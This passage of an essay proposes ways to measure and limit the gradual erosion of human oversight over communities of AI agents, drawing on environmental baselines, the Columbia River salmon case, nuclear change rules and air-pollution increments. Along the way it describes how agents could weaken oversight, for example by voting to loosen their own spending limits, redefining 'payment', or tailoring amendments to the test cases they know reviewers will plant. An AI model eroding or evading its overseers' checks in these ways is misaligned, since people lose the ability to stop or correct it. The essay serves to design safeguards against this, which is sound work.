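Rules also have a much better-documented past. In one of the Canadian examples, a migratory bird's habitat has shrunk from 10,000 square kilometres to 1,000 in 50 years, but reliable population records may go back only 25 years. A reviewer of rules can look up the original text, but it will not show how well oversight worked in practice. If nobody timed how long it took to stop an agent under the original rules, that figure may be as hard to recover as the old bird count. A community would need to take such measurements before its first amendment.

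The salmon's needs also set a threshold that does not depend on the baseline. A flow of 7.7 is too low for them whether the assessor starts from 10 or from 8.7. A loss limit of 10%, by contrast, protects less oversight when measured from a lower baseline. Some oversight functions may have a threshold like the salmon's. If an agent could empty an account in ten minutes, people would need to be able to stop it in less than ten, however quickly they could stop it under the original rules.

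A loss limit would be stricter than most environmental thresholds, since agents could not exceed it just by deciding that the loss was justified. But a ledger of amendments covers less than an environmental assessment, which counts actions of every kind. If the operators switched to agents that work ten times as fast, or halved the number of people on duty at night, humans would become less able to stop an agent in time, even though nobody had amended a rule. These changes are like the logging on the river, and a reviewer who followed the environmental method would count them too.

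## Which baseline should an amendment be judged against?

Environmental assessors often compare a new project with conditions just before it, so their baseline moves with every project that officials approve. A community of agents could likewise judge each amendment to its oversight rules against the rules now in force. It could also use the rules as first adopted, the last version an outside reviewer approved, the strongest protection the rules ever gave, or a minimum level of working oversight that applies whatever the rules used to be. Each baseline has its own weakness, so the safest choice is probably to compare every amendment with the original rules and also enforce a minimum level of oversight.

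### One spending limit, five baselines

Suppose agents may spend up to $100 at a time without human approval, and someone proposes ten amendments in a row, each raising that limit by 25%. The agents may pass an amendment by their own vote if it leaves the limit no more than 25% above the baseline. Anything higher needs outside approval.

The minimum level works differently because it concerns what people can still prevent. Suppose each agent makes at most four payments a day without approval, and a person checks the accounts every evening. The operators decide that an agent must never be able to spend more than $2,000 between checks.

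| Baseline | What happens to the amendments | Where the sum ends |
|---|---|---|
| Rules now in force | All ten pass | $931 |
| Rules as first adopted | The first passes and the second fails | $125 |
| Last version approved by an outside reviewer | Every second amendment goes to the reviewer | $125 if she refuses the first request, $931 if she approves all five |
| Strongest protection ever reached | The first passes and the second fails, because the sum has never been below $100 | $125 |
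| Minimum level of working oversight | Seven pass and the eighth fails | $477 |

Comparing amendments with the current rules has advantages. Voters know those rules and can see their effects, and if the original $100 was a guess made on launch day, the community has no reason to be bound by it. But the tenth amendment, which raises the sum from $745 to $931, is the same 25% rise as the first, so voters never decide on the ninefold total increase.

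Judging amendments against the original rules stops the slide even if nobody notices it. The second amendment would bring the sum to $156, so it fails however sensible it sounds. But the original rules become outdated. If prices rise by 3% a year, $125 will buy after seven and a half years what $100 bought at the start, so the agents will have used up their whole allowance just to keep pace with prices. People also tend to write strict rules for an untested system, and relaxing them as evidence comes in would always count as a loss. The community can replace an outdated baseline, but whoever has the power to do that can also stop past losses from being counted.

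The original rules may also be too weak a baseline. Suppose they included no audit, the community added a monthly one in its second year, and the agents voted to abolish it in the third. Nothing has been lost relative to the original rules. If the baseline is instead the strongest protection ever reached, abolishing the audit counts as a loss, and the agents need outside approval to do it.

Protecting improvements in this way gives agents a reason not to tighten a rule in an emergency. If they cut the spending limit to $40 for a month after a run of fraudulent invoices, they could then raise it only to $50 by their own vote, and would need permission to return to the original $100. One remedy is to let emergency measures expire automatically without counting toward the baseline. The baseline may also combine the strictest spending limit from one year with the fastest procedure for stopping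 an agent from another, and so describe a system that never existed and might not have worked.

An outside reviewer can keep the baseline up to date without letting the agents move it themselves, but her own sense of what is normal can shift. The second amendment would raise the sum the agents can spend to $156, which is 56% above $100, and she approves it. The fourth would raise it to $244, again 56% above the last sum she approved. Having accepted one such increase, she may find it hard to justify refusing the next, and after five approvals the agents can spend $931. She needs to see each request compared with both the original $100 and her last decision.

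A minimum level most directly protects what people care about, and it also applies to changes made without an amendment. After five amendments, an agent can spend $305 per payment. If the operators then check the accounts only every second day to save work, an agent could make eight payments and spend $2,441 between checks, which is over the $2,000 maximum.

But judging amendments against the minimum level allows any weakening of oversight that stays above it. In the example, the sum rises almost fivefold before anyone objects. The community also has to know where the minimum lies, and if $2,000 is too generous, this baseline gives no earlier warning. The lack of earlier warning is the main reason to compare amendments with the original rules as well. In the example, that comparison would have brought in the outside approver at the second amendment.

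### Salmon, dams and the "reference operation"

Courts have also had to choose baselines in constitutional and voting cases, but a dispute about salmon shows the danger of a bad choice most clearly. In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reviewed an assessment of the dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers. Young salmon and steelhead have to pass several dams on their way to the sea, and many die. Thirteen species in the area were officially listed as threatened or endangered.

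Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise the continued existence of threatened or endangered species. The two agencies that run the dams therefore had to consult the National Marine Fisheries Service, which sets out its conclusions in a biological opinion. In 2000, the Service found that running the dams as proposed would jeopardise eight of the species, but it thought extra measures, including hatcheries and habitat work elsewhere, would prevent this. A district court disagreed in 2003, because some of that work had not gone through the required consultation and some was not reasonably certain to happen.

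The Service tried again in 2004 and found no jeopardy to any of the thirteen species. It had changed the comparison, and it did not point to any improvement in the fish or in how the dams affected them.

For the new opinion, the Service devised a "reference operation", a hypothetical way of running the existing dams that it considered the best possible for the fish. It also decided that some operations for irrigation, flood control and power generation were unavoidable once the dams existed, and left these out of the action under review. It then compared the proposed operation with the reference. It would consider the existing condition of the fish only if the difference was appreciable.

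Suppose, for example, the dams would kill 60 of every 100 young fish under the proposed operation and 57 under the reference operation. The Service would begin with the difference of three. If it judged that difference negligible, it would never consider whether an already failing population could survive the loss of 60.

The Ninth Circuit rejected this approach. Judge Sidney Thomas wrote that it would let a species disappear gradually as long as each step was modest enough, and that the Act was meant to prevent such a "slow slide into oblivion". Under the Service's framework, he added, "the dead fish were really alive". The court also did not accept that the excluded operations were unavoidable. Congress had told the agencies to control floods and supply power but had not specified how, or how much power, so the agencies still had discretion. The Service admitted that it had adopted the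 reference operation partly to avoid working out exactly how far that discretion extended.

A community of agents could make the same mistake without intending to deceive. Its operators might declare round-the-clock service a business necessity and put all the night-time payments that no human sees into the baseline. A reviewer would then assess only daytime activity and might truthfully report that little had changed.

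The Ninth Circuit required the Service to judge the new harm in its actual context, including the damaged state of the river. The court accepted that the existence of the dams belonged in the baseline, so agencies did not have to compare every action with an undammed river. It also did not make them answer for all the harm that others had already done. Agencies could still act when a species was already in jeopardy, provided that they did not add to the danger, but they could not push a species from precarious survival into likely extinction.

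This makes the ruling closer to a minimum level than to an original baseline. Past damage makes the next loss harder to approve, because a population near extinction can absorb less. Like a minimum level, though, the ruling does nothing about a healthy population's decline until the species is threatened or endangered, because these duties apply only from that point. For a community of agents, the loss of oversight is easiest to stop early, while humans still have enough control to object.

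### Reactors that change a little at a time

US nuclear regulators deliberately use a moving baseline. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule dating from 1962, a company may alter its reactor without prior approval if the change meets certain criteria. The company compares the change with its safety analysis report, which describes the plant and how it would withstand accidents, as updated to reflect earlier changes. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission document that revised the criteria, explains that companies should decide on the basis of the most complete and accurate information. This makes good engineering sense, because if a company replaced a pump ten years ago, calculations that assume the old pump no longer describe the plant.

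Before 1999, a company needed approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident. The new rule allowed "minimal" increases without approval. For radiation doses after an accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined "minimal" as no more than 10% of the remaining margin between the calculated dose and the legal limit. In one of its examples, control room staff would receive 4 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the limit is 5 rem. A change could therefore add up to 0.1 rem without approval, but one that added 0.5 rem would need it.

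The permitted increases shrink as the dose approaches the limit, so no number of them can exceed it, but their total can still be large. Suppose the calculated dose to the thyroid is 25 rem and the limit is 300. The margin is 275 rem, and one change may use a tenth of it, raising the dose by 27.5 rem to 52.5. After ten such maximum changes, the dose would be 300 − 275 × 0.9^10, or about 204 rem, about eight times the original dose. In practice, the regulator's guidelines for particular accidents, such as 75 rem for a fuel-handling accident, would often end the series much sooner.

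The same formula could improve the spending rule. At four payments a day, a maximum of $2,000 between checks allows $500 per payment, so the agents start with $400 of room. The first amendment uses $25 of it and the second uses $31. The third would use $39, but a tenth of the remaining room is now only $34, so it needs outside approval. A moving baseline is much safer when there is also a fixed limit and each amendment may use only a small share of the remaining room.

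Some commenters on the nuclear proposal noticed that a moving baseline can also penalise improvement. Suppose a company makes its plant safer and the calculated dose falls from 50 rem to 25. The next change may then raise the dose only to 52.5 rem, whereas it could have raised it to 75 if the company had left the plant alone. The company could still reach 75 through further small changes, but not if the baseline were set at the strongest protection ever reached.

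The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was worried about accumulation. Its 1998 proposal would have required companies to describe how each change affected the probability and consequences of accidents and the safety margins, so that its staff could track the cumulative effect. *Plans for Final Rule* (Travers, 1999), a paper from the staff to the commissioners, reported "strong opposition". Companies said that the work would be burdensome and that they could not easily add up probabilities that their engineers had judged in words rather than numbers. The staff added that the definition of "minimal" would prevent even a series of changes from exceeding the limits, and recommended dropping the requirement. The Commission dropped it in the final rule.

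The staff's argument is convincing for radiation doses, where there is a number to subtract from, but much weaker for the probability of accidents. Travers acknowledged that the staff had looked for a general figure for a minimal increase in probability and found no meaningful one. The final rule required an accident to stay in its frequency class, such as accidents not expected during the life of the plant, but such classes can be broad. Companies still had to keep their safety reports up to date and send in a summary of changes at least every two years. An inspector might be able to reconstruct the total effect from these, but the final rule omitted the proposed duty to report each change's effect. Many oversight functions are more like accident probabilities than doses, because people judge them in words, so a community should not assume that small steps will add up safely.

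The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed no increase, even a minimal one, beyond the limits for the barriers that keep radioactive material inside a reactor, such as the metal cladding around the fuel. A company needs approval to exceed or alter one of these limits, even to make it stricter.

### The first assessment as a baseline in EU law

The EU's AI Act judges changes to an AI system against a fixed baseline, the initial conformity assessment, in which the provider establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines the Act's definition of a "substantial modification", a change that can oblige the provider to have the system assessed again. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements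 for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

A provider that makes fifty small updates therefore cannot defend the last one merely by showing that it differs little from the forty-ninth. But if the provider had planned for sums of up to $1,000 and assessed the risks at that level, all ten amendments in the spending example might fall within the original assessment. That could be reasonable, since somebody would have considered the $1,000 case in advance, but it could also be a way to approve all the amendments on the first day. The definition refers to an assessment that the provider carries out, so an outsider may never have examined the baseline. Anyone who adopts a fixed baseline for agents should list the changes they expect and how far each may go, and ask an outside reviewer to approve that list as well as the rules.

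Agents complicate the test because they can change without anyone updating them. Nannini and colleagues do not count it as a substantial modification when an agent chooses among tools that the provider documented and tested. Learning that alters the underlying model after release may count as one if the provider did not plan for it. The hardest cases are agents that discover new uses for their tools or build up memories that gradually alter how they work. Without good records, nobody can tell such a change from ordinary variation in an agent's behaviour. Nannini and colleagues propose saving dated snapshots of each agent's tools, memory and policy settings, and continually comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. Their paper is a legal analysis and does not test whether this would work.

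### When people forget the starting point

A community can write down a fixed baseline and still lose it if the people who apply it forget what conditions used to be like. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and does the same, so the profession gradually comes to accept depleted stocks as normal, even though everyone may count accurately.

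A moving baseline is part of the review procedure, so people can change it. But the shift Pauly described happens in people's expectations, so it can undermine a review even when the official baseline stays fixed. A supervisor who joins after the seventh spending amendment learns that agents may spend up to $477. When someone proposes raising the limit to $596, she may regard the original $100 as outdated, even if it appears at the top of the page.

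A generation of agents may last only as long as a single task. An agent with no memory of earlier tasks cannot point out that things used to be different, as an old fisherman could.

Official documents can also change to match a decline in performance. In another example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a plant's safety report states that its emergency pumps deliver 700 gallons of water a minute, but tests show that they now deliver only 500. The company calculates that 500 is enough, leaves the pumps as they are and changes the figure in the report, without needing approval. This may be entirely safe, since the reactor's barriers would still hold. But a new engineer who reads the updated report will see that the pumps meet their specification, not that they have lost more than a quarter of their flow.

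### What to freeze

Freezing a baseline means keeping a record complete enough for later comparisons, while still allowing the rules to change. The text of the rules is easy to preserve, because someone outside the community can keep a copy that the agents cannot edit. The copy should include definitions and any other documents the rules depend on.

A rule's interpretation is harder to preserve than its wording. When the Service issued its 2004 opinion on the salmon, the relevant regulation still referred to "both the survival and recovery" of a species. The Ninth Circuit found that the Service had consistently considered both until 2004, when it began to treat survival as sufficient. The court gave the new reading less weight because it departed sharply from the old one. The court could do this only because the earlier opinions were still available.

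The meaning of "payment" in the spending rule could change in the same way. If it first meant a whole invoice and later came to mean a single instalment, agents could pay a $400 invoice in four parts without asking anyone. To guard against this, the founders could record decided cases, such as "a $400 invoice in four instalments needs approval", along with the rules. Reviewers could then check from time to time whether people and agents still decide those cases the same way.

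The frozen record should also cover the tools that agents use to act and the tools that people use to watch and stop them. A rule that a human may stop any agent protects less once the agent can start copies of itself on other machines, or once the operators have replaced a live display with a daily email. The snapshots that Nannini and colleagues propose would cover the agents' tools, but somebody would have to keep similar records of the supervisors' tools.

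Staffing matters just as much. If one person spends an eight-hour day on 40 requests for approval, she has 12 minutes for each. If the agents later send her 400, she has just over a minute, and her approval means much less even though the rule hasn't changed. The record should therefore show how many people did the work, during which hours, and how many requests they handled. It should also show which checks were running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that taking a component out of service for a long time seems to have the same effect as removing it. A human check that the operators suspended six months ago as a temporary measure and never restored should likewise be treated as removed.

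A less obvious part of the baseline is the method of measurement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was concerned that a company might revise its safety calculations, update its report, and then find that a later alteration to the plant no longer needed approval. It therefore restricted changes to the calculations too. In one of its examples, a company wants to raise its figure for how strongly pipes damp earthquake shaking from 0.5% to 2%. The calculated stress would fall, but the pipes would be no stronger. Similarly, supervisors might time emergency drills from the moment an agent misbehaves, then switch to timing them from the moment a person receives the alert. The measured stopping time would fall, even though the agent had just as long to do damage.

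The founders cannot keep every part of the original arrangement working. A company may retire the model that its first agents used, and the people who supervised them will eventually leave. But the founders can keep the first day's measurements, including how many deliberately planted errors the approver found, and instructions for repeating each test in the same way.

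## How can the loss of oversight be measured and added up?

Reviewers can measure oversight by testing what people can still do under the rules, one function at a time, and comparing the results with those from when the rules first took effect. Adding up the losses is harder because human checks back each other up, so several small cuts can do far more damage than reviewers would predict from assessing each one separately. Reviewers therefore need to test the whole amended set of rules at once.

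### Six functions and how to measure them

An oversight function is one thing that oversight must be able to do. It corresponds to a valued component in environmental assessment. The functions and indicators below are a proposal, not an established standard.

| Oversight function | Possible indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| See what agents do | Share of deliberately planted harmful actions that a person notices within an hour | Staff may learn to recognise the planted ones |
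| Approve actions beforehand | Share of the money agents spend that a person approved first | A person may approve without reading |
| Stop an agent | Longest time from the start of misbehaviour to a full stop in unannounced drills | A drill may miss copies of the agent on other machines |
| Reverse actions | Share of actions, by value, that people can undo within a day | A refund may depend on the recipient's goodwill |
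| Audit | Audits per year by people whom neither agents nor operators can dismiss, and the share of records they check | Auditors may rely on logs that the agents write |
| Give notice before rules change | Days between publishing an amendment and voting on it | Two weeks' notice is of little use if fifty amendments arrive together |

Whether a loss shows up at all can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose agents make 990 payments of $10 in a month and ten of $5,000, and a person must approve the large ones. That rule covers 1% of the payments but more than 80% of the money. If the agents abolish it, a reviewer who counts payments will record a tiny loss.

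Averages can also mislead, so the table uses the longest time taken to stop an agent. If 19 drills each take one minute and the twentieth takes 41, the average is three minutes. But an agent that can empty an account in ten minutes would have had time to do so in the twentieth drill.

Percentages can also mislead, because the same change can look larger or smaller depending on what is measured. When the time to stop an agent goes from two minutes to four, the time rises by 100% but the speed of stopping falls by 50%. When a monitor's detection rate drops from 99% to 98%, it catches about 1% fewer harmful actions and misses twice as many. A loss limit of 10% therefore means little until somebody specifies which quantity it applies to. Founders would do better to state most limits in the function's own units, for example that no stop may take longer than five minutes.

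### One total or six floors

Combining the six indicators into a single score makes it easy to compare the result with a single limit, but can hide a large loss in one function. Suppose reviewers rate each function from 0 to 100, all six start at 80, and the combined score is their average. The agents then pass amendments that raise the scores for seeing what agents do and for notice of new rules to 100, but cut the score for stopping an agent to 40. The average is still 80, even though people have lost half their ability to stop an agent.

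Unequal weights would not solve this. If stopping an agent counts for half the total and each of the other functions for a tenth, the same amendments lower the total by a fifth, to 64. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides whether the total falls, and an agent that wants an amendment to pass could propose new weights instead.

The alternative is to set a separate loss limit for each function. With a limit of 10%, no score may fall below 72 without outside approval, whatever happens to the others. The amendments in the example would breach this limit because one score is 40.

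Floors block some sensible exchanges. For example, agents might propose to drop human approval of small refunds and instead hold each refund for a day so that anyone could cancel it. This would lower one score and raise another, and people may end up better protected. Under separate floors, the proposal goes to the outside approver, who can accept it. This takes longer, but the agents should probably not decide on their own which human powers are interchangeable.

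Testing six floors also produces more false alarms than testing one total. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach, and the errors are independent, at least one of the six will do so about 26% of the time. Reviewers should repeat a failed test before they refuse an amendment because of it.

A more serious problem is that all six functions could fall to just above their floors, in which case each would pass but the combined loss could still be large.

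### Three checks that catch 80% each

Suppose a harmful action has to get past an automatic filter, a human approver and a daily review of accounts before it does lasting damage. Each catches 80% of harmful actions, and they work independently, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. The share that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now the agents propose three amendments, each of which saves time by cutting one check from 80% to 60%. A different reviewer assesses each amendment, assuming the other two checks stay as they are. Each reviewer finds that the share slipping through would double to 1.6%, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. Adding the three increases to the original 0.8% gives a prediction of 3.2%.

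| Rules in force | Calculation | Share that slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.8% |
| One check cut | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 1.6% |
| Two checks cut | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 3.2% |
| All three cut | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 6.4% |

The true figure after all three amendments is 6.4%, twice the prediction. If agents attempt 10,000 harmful actions in a year, 640 succeed, up from 80 before the amendments. Each reviewer's arithmetic was correct, but each assumed that the other two checks were at full strength, and by the end all three had been weakened.

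If a ledger recorded each amendment's effect on the day it passed, the entries would be 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points. They would add up to this total, but each entry depends on the order of the amendments. The cuts are equally severe, yet the last one appears four times as harmful as the first. If the community later repeals the first amendment, the rate falls by 3.2 points, from 6.4% to 3.2%, so a reviewer who subtracted the original entry of 0.8 would get the wrong rate.

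Multiplying the effects would work better than adding them here, because each cut doubles the misses and three cuts multiply them by eight. But multiplying works only if the checks are independent. In the extreme case, all three catch exactly the same 80% of harmful actions, perhaps because they all read the same log, and 20% slip through. If an amendment weakens one check to 60%, nothing changes, because the other two still catch everything it now misses. Weakening a second changes nothing either, but weakening the third to the same 60% doubles the share that slips through to 40%. An assessor who considered each amendment separately, with the other two checks intact, would correctly conclude each time that it did no harm.

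An amendment can also make checks more likely to fail together. Suppose the agents propose to run all three checks through a shared dashboard that is out of service 2% of the time. Each check's detection rate falls only from 80% to 78.4%. But all three checks fail during an outage, so the share that they all miss rises from 0.8% to about 2.8%.

Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a company that wants to alter a reactor should examine whether the change would introduce a new common cause or weaken an existing defence against one. One such defence is diversity, for example using equipment from different manufacturers or equipment that works on different principles. Among AI agents,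 two monitors that run on the same language model may well have the same blind spots. If two monitors run on different models, moving one to the other's model to save money could therefore reduce oversight, even if the new monitor scores just as well on its own.

Reviewers therefore have to set up the complete rules as they would stand after the amendment, send planted harmful actions through all the checks together, and count how many get through. They can't work out the total effect by adding or multiplying the separate effects.

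This takes a lot of test cases. If the true failure rate is 0.8%, a test of 100 harmful actions has about a 45% chance of finding no failures, and still about a 20% chance if the rate has doubled. With 10,000 cases, reviewers would expect about 80 failures before the amendment and 160 after it, a difference that is hard to mistake for luck. Automatic checks can handle that many cases but a human approver can't, so for human checks the community will have to accept rougher estimates or pool results over months.

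### Limits on added reactor risk

The NRC has more experience than most bodies with adding up small reductions in safety. Its Guide 1.174 applies when a company needs the regulator's approval for a change, so it does not cover the smaller changes that companies make on their own under 10 CFR 50.59. The company usually relies on a probabilistic risk assessment, which models the combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside events that could cause an accident and estimates how often each combination would happen. The main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of operation.

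| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the proposal |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the company can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times stricter, covers accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency measures outside the plant could take effect. A change must satisfy both sets.

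Fifty changes in the smallest category, each adding 0.9 in a million, would together add 45 in a million, almost half of the 1-in-10,000 total, and none would require anyone to calculate that total. The NRC partly addresses this by saying that if there are signs of a total well above 1 in 10,000, the company should look for ways to reduce the risk rather than add to it. It also asks companies to track cumulative risk.

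Ideally, the risk model already includes all earlier changes. If the company has submitted a change for approval but not yet added it to the model, it should list the calculated change in risk, the equipment and procedures affected, any qualitative arguments it made, any compensating measures, and the results of monitoring. A community of agents could use this list for its ledger almost unchanged. The list can include effects that nobody can quantify, and it names the equipment involved, so a reviewer can see when two changes affect the same safeguard.

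The baseline moves under this method because the model incorporates each change. But the company recalculates the current risk of the whole plant, including the interactions the model represents. The guideline for that total stays at 1 in 10,000. In the three-checks example, a reviewer who recalculated the total this way would find the 6.4%.

The NRC's limits are deliberately imprecise, and it keeps some discretion to approve a proposal near or slightly beyond them. Companies that approve their own changes don't have this discretion. They must treat an exceeded guideline as a failure, though they can then apply to the regulator. Agents that vote on their own oversight are also approving their own changes, so their loss limit should be equally firm.

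The NRC also looks beyond the risk figure. It distinguishes four layers of defence: a robust design that prevents problems from starting, systems that stop problems from damaging the core, containment of radioactive material, and protection of the public through measures such as evacuation. The company should show that the change would not significantly weaken any of these layers, much as separate floors would require. When a company bundles several changes, it should not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from earthquakes. The NRC is also wary of companies that compensate for weaker equipment with procedures for staff to follow. The equivalent for agents would be to remove a technical block on payments above $500 and tell someone to watch for them instead.

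The method depends on a detailed model of the plant, with failure rates for its equipment, and nobody has a comparable model for the oversight of AI agents. The NRC also concedes that analysts cannot explicitly assess how an organisation's performance affects a plant's risk. This makes the calculation hard to copy for human oversight, much of which consists of how well an organisation performs. The limits on each layer and the form of the ledger are easier to copy.

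In June 2026, the regulator announced Guide 1.261, which offers an alternative to the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 for certain plants whose licences rest more heavily on risk assessment, according to NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026). It has not replaced Guide 1.174. NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list of guides last updated in August 2024, shows the 2018 version of Guide 1.174 as the latest. The surrounding rules may soon change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026 that would rewrite much of how companies license and modify reactors. ACRS, a committee that advises the regulator on reactor safety, reviewed the use of risk assessment in 10 CFR 50.59 as one of the proposal's main topics.

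### A fixed allowance for added pollution

US air-quality law has something closer to a loss limit with a fixed baseline. Where the air is cleaner than national standards require, the Clean Air Act allows the concentration of a pollutant to rise by only a fixed amount, called an increment, above a baseline. The baseline is roughly the concentration in the local air when the first company applied for a permit to build a major source of pollution there. Each new source uses up part of the increment.

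For sulphur dioxide, the increment in most such areas is 20 micrograms per cubic metre, as an annual average. In large national parks and wilderness areas it is 2. Suppose a refinery in an ordinary area adds 8 to the baseline and a power station adds 7, which leaves 5 of the 20. A smelter that would add 6 cannot get a permit, even though it would pollute less than either of the others. Its owner could shrink the project or arrange for an existing plant to cut its emissions, since a real reduction frees up part of the increment.

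The law also sets increments of 91 micrograms over 24 hours and 512 over three hours. A plant that emits in bursts might stay within the annual increment but exceed the three-hour one, and a low annual average doesn't offset that. Pollution from traffic growth or small businesses after the baseline date also counts against the increment, even if it didn't require a major permit.

This method would suit oversight functions whose losses add up. If the original rules gave 14 days' notice of an amendment and the community allowed a total loss of four days, agents could cut two days and then one more, but another cut of two would fail. Adding losses would give the wrong answer for detection rates, because the miss rates of two weakened checks multiply, whereas sulphur dioxide from two chimneys adds up. For functions that depend on several checks, the fixed allowance could still work, but reviewers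 would have to test the whole system to find out how much of it remains.

### Replaying stored test cases

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment on AI agents. The agents wrote new behavioural rules for themselves after failing at tasks, and separate software that they could not edit determined which rules would last. The rules concerned how to do the work, such as how to use a tool, not human oversight, but the method tests a changed set of rules against what used to work.

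When an agent proposes a rule, the software replays up to three stored cases of the failure that prompted it and up to two "protected" cases, in which the agent previously did well by some measure. It scores each replay from 0 to 1 on several measures. The rule has to raise the score it targets by at least 0.05 in one of the failure cases, and no score in any replayed case may fall by 0.05 or more. A larger gain elsewhere does not compensate for such a fall. A separate guard replays all the stored cases under all the rules in force, and it also does not offset losses against gains.

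Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on office-style app tasks, command-line work and customer service, in 16 pairs of runs with and without the system. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system kept 1,244. Replay alone decided 383 of the rejections. In 211 of those (55%), the rule had fixed the failure it targeted but harmed a protected case, in one instance lowering the task-completion score by 0.60. These 211 rules were about a quarter of the roughly 800 proposals that replay decided either way. The true share may be higher, since the system checked at most two protected cases each time.

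A community that asked only whether each amendment achieved its purpose would have accepted all 211. This is good evidence that agents often propose changes with harmful side effects they have not noticed, at least when the changes concern their own work.

It is much less clear that the gate improved the agents. Their average task score was higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. In the larger of those two comparisons, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The researchers did not test a version that accepted every proposed rule immediately, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad rules and how much from having new rules at all.

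When GPT-5.6 Luna worked through the app tasks, the system's advantage fell steadily from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate individually. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have contradicted each other or crowded the agent's attention. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they could track only five of the 16 pairs this way, and three of the five showed the opposite trend. Chance alone would produce a decline this clear in at least one of five such series about one time in ten.

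The guard missed the decline. It replays only stored cases, so it cannot detect harm to anything else. It checks for a drop of 0.05 in a single case, whereas this loss consisted of small drops spread over many tasks. A replay also may not reproduce live work, in which an agent has to find the right rule among 70. A reviewer of oversight rules would face the same difficulties, and should watch the average over all cases as well as the worst single drop. They should also compare scores with those from the first day rather than those from the previous test.

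The design has other limits. The measures cover only how reliably agents complete tasks, although the researchers say the same guard could handle safety or permission signals. The researchers assume the agent is not trying to defeat the system. The command-line tasks could not be replayed, so the software only checked whether the original failure became rarer over the next three sessions. That check cannot detect side effects. The system also raised total costs by 72% and made runs take 1.7 to 7 times as long.

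Replaying cases for human oversight would take even more work, because some of the cases need people. A reviewer can run old payment requests through an automatic filter overnight, but a drill in which someone has to notice and stop a rogue agent takes up that person's working day. The stored cases would also need to stay secret from the agents. An agent that knew which harmful actions the reviewers would plant could draft an amendment that removed every check except the ones that catch those actions.

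### Weaker oversight under the same rules

All these methods start from a proposed change, but oversight can weaken even when no rule changes. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, its user eventually approves without paying attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for instance, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests.

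Over longer periods, people may lose the skills they would need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues trace this to Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train new models on the reactions of people who were no longer overseeing models properly.

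The paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from users' own accounts, and it does not show how fast or how far an approver's attention declines. The basic claim is still plausible enough that a community should measure for such a decline.

In the three-checks example, fatigue and carelessness could weaken oversight as much as any amendment. If the human approver grows tired and her detection rate slips from 80% to 60%, the share of harmful actions that get through doubles to 1.6%. If the people who maintain the filter and review the accounts also grow careless to the same degree, the share reaches 6.4%. A ledger of amendments would show neither increase, because the text of the rules has not changed.

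Reviewers can separate the loss caused by fading attention from the loss caused by amendments by testing today's staff under both the original and the current rules. Suppose 0.8% of planted actions slipped through on the first day. Today, 1.6% slip through under the original rules and 3.2% under the amended ones. Fading attention has then doubled the rate, and the amendments have doubled it again. Both losses should count toward the loss limit, since a harmful action does the same damage whichever allowed it through. Removing a check is also more dangerous when the remaining ones are weak, so fading attention should reduce the room for amendments, even if the agents object that this penalises them for tired staff. The community can recover that room by fixing the staffing.

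Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies such as rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their practical skills, and adding pauses at important decisions. None of these requires an amendment, so oversight can also improve without any record in the rules.

Approval fatigue can make a stricter rule weaken oversight. Suppose the community lowers the sum that needs human approval from $100 to $10, and the approver's daily requests rise from 40 to 400. People now formally control far more of what the agents spend. But if the approver starts skimming and catches 30% of the fraudulent requests above $100, down from 80%, the large frauds that matter most are three and a half times as likely to get past her.

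## Why have cumulative-effects reviews so often been weak?

Most cumulative-effects reviews have been weak because governments attached them to decisions about one project at a time. A company seeking a permit usually has to assess the cumulative effects itself, although it knows little about other companies' plans. Officials often have no agreed level of total damage at which they must refuse a permit. Evidence from Canada and the United States suggests that the reviews often improve individual projects but seldom stop damage from building up.

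### Six problems in Canadian assessments

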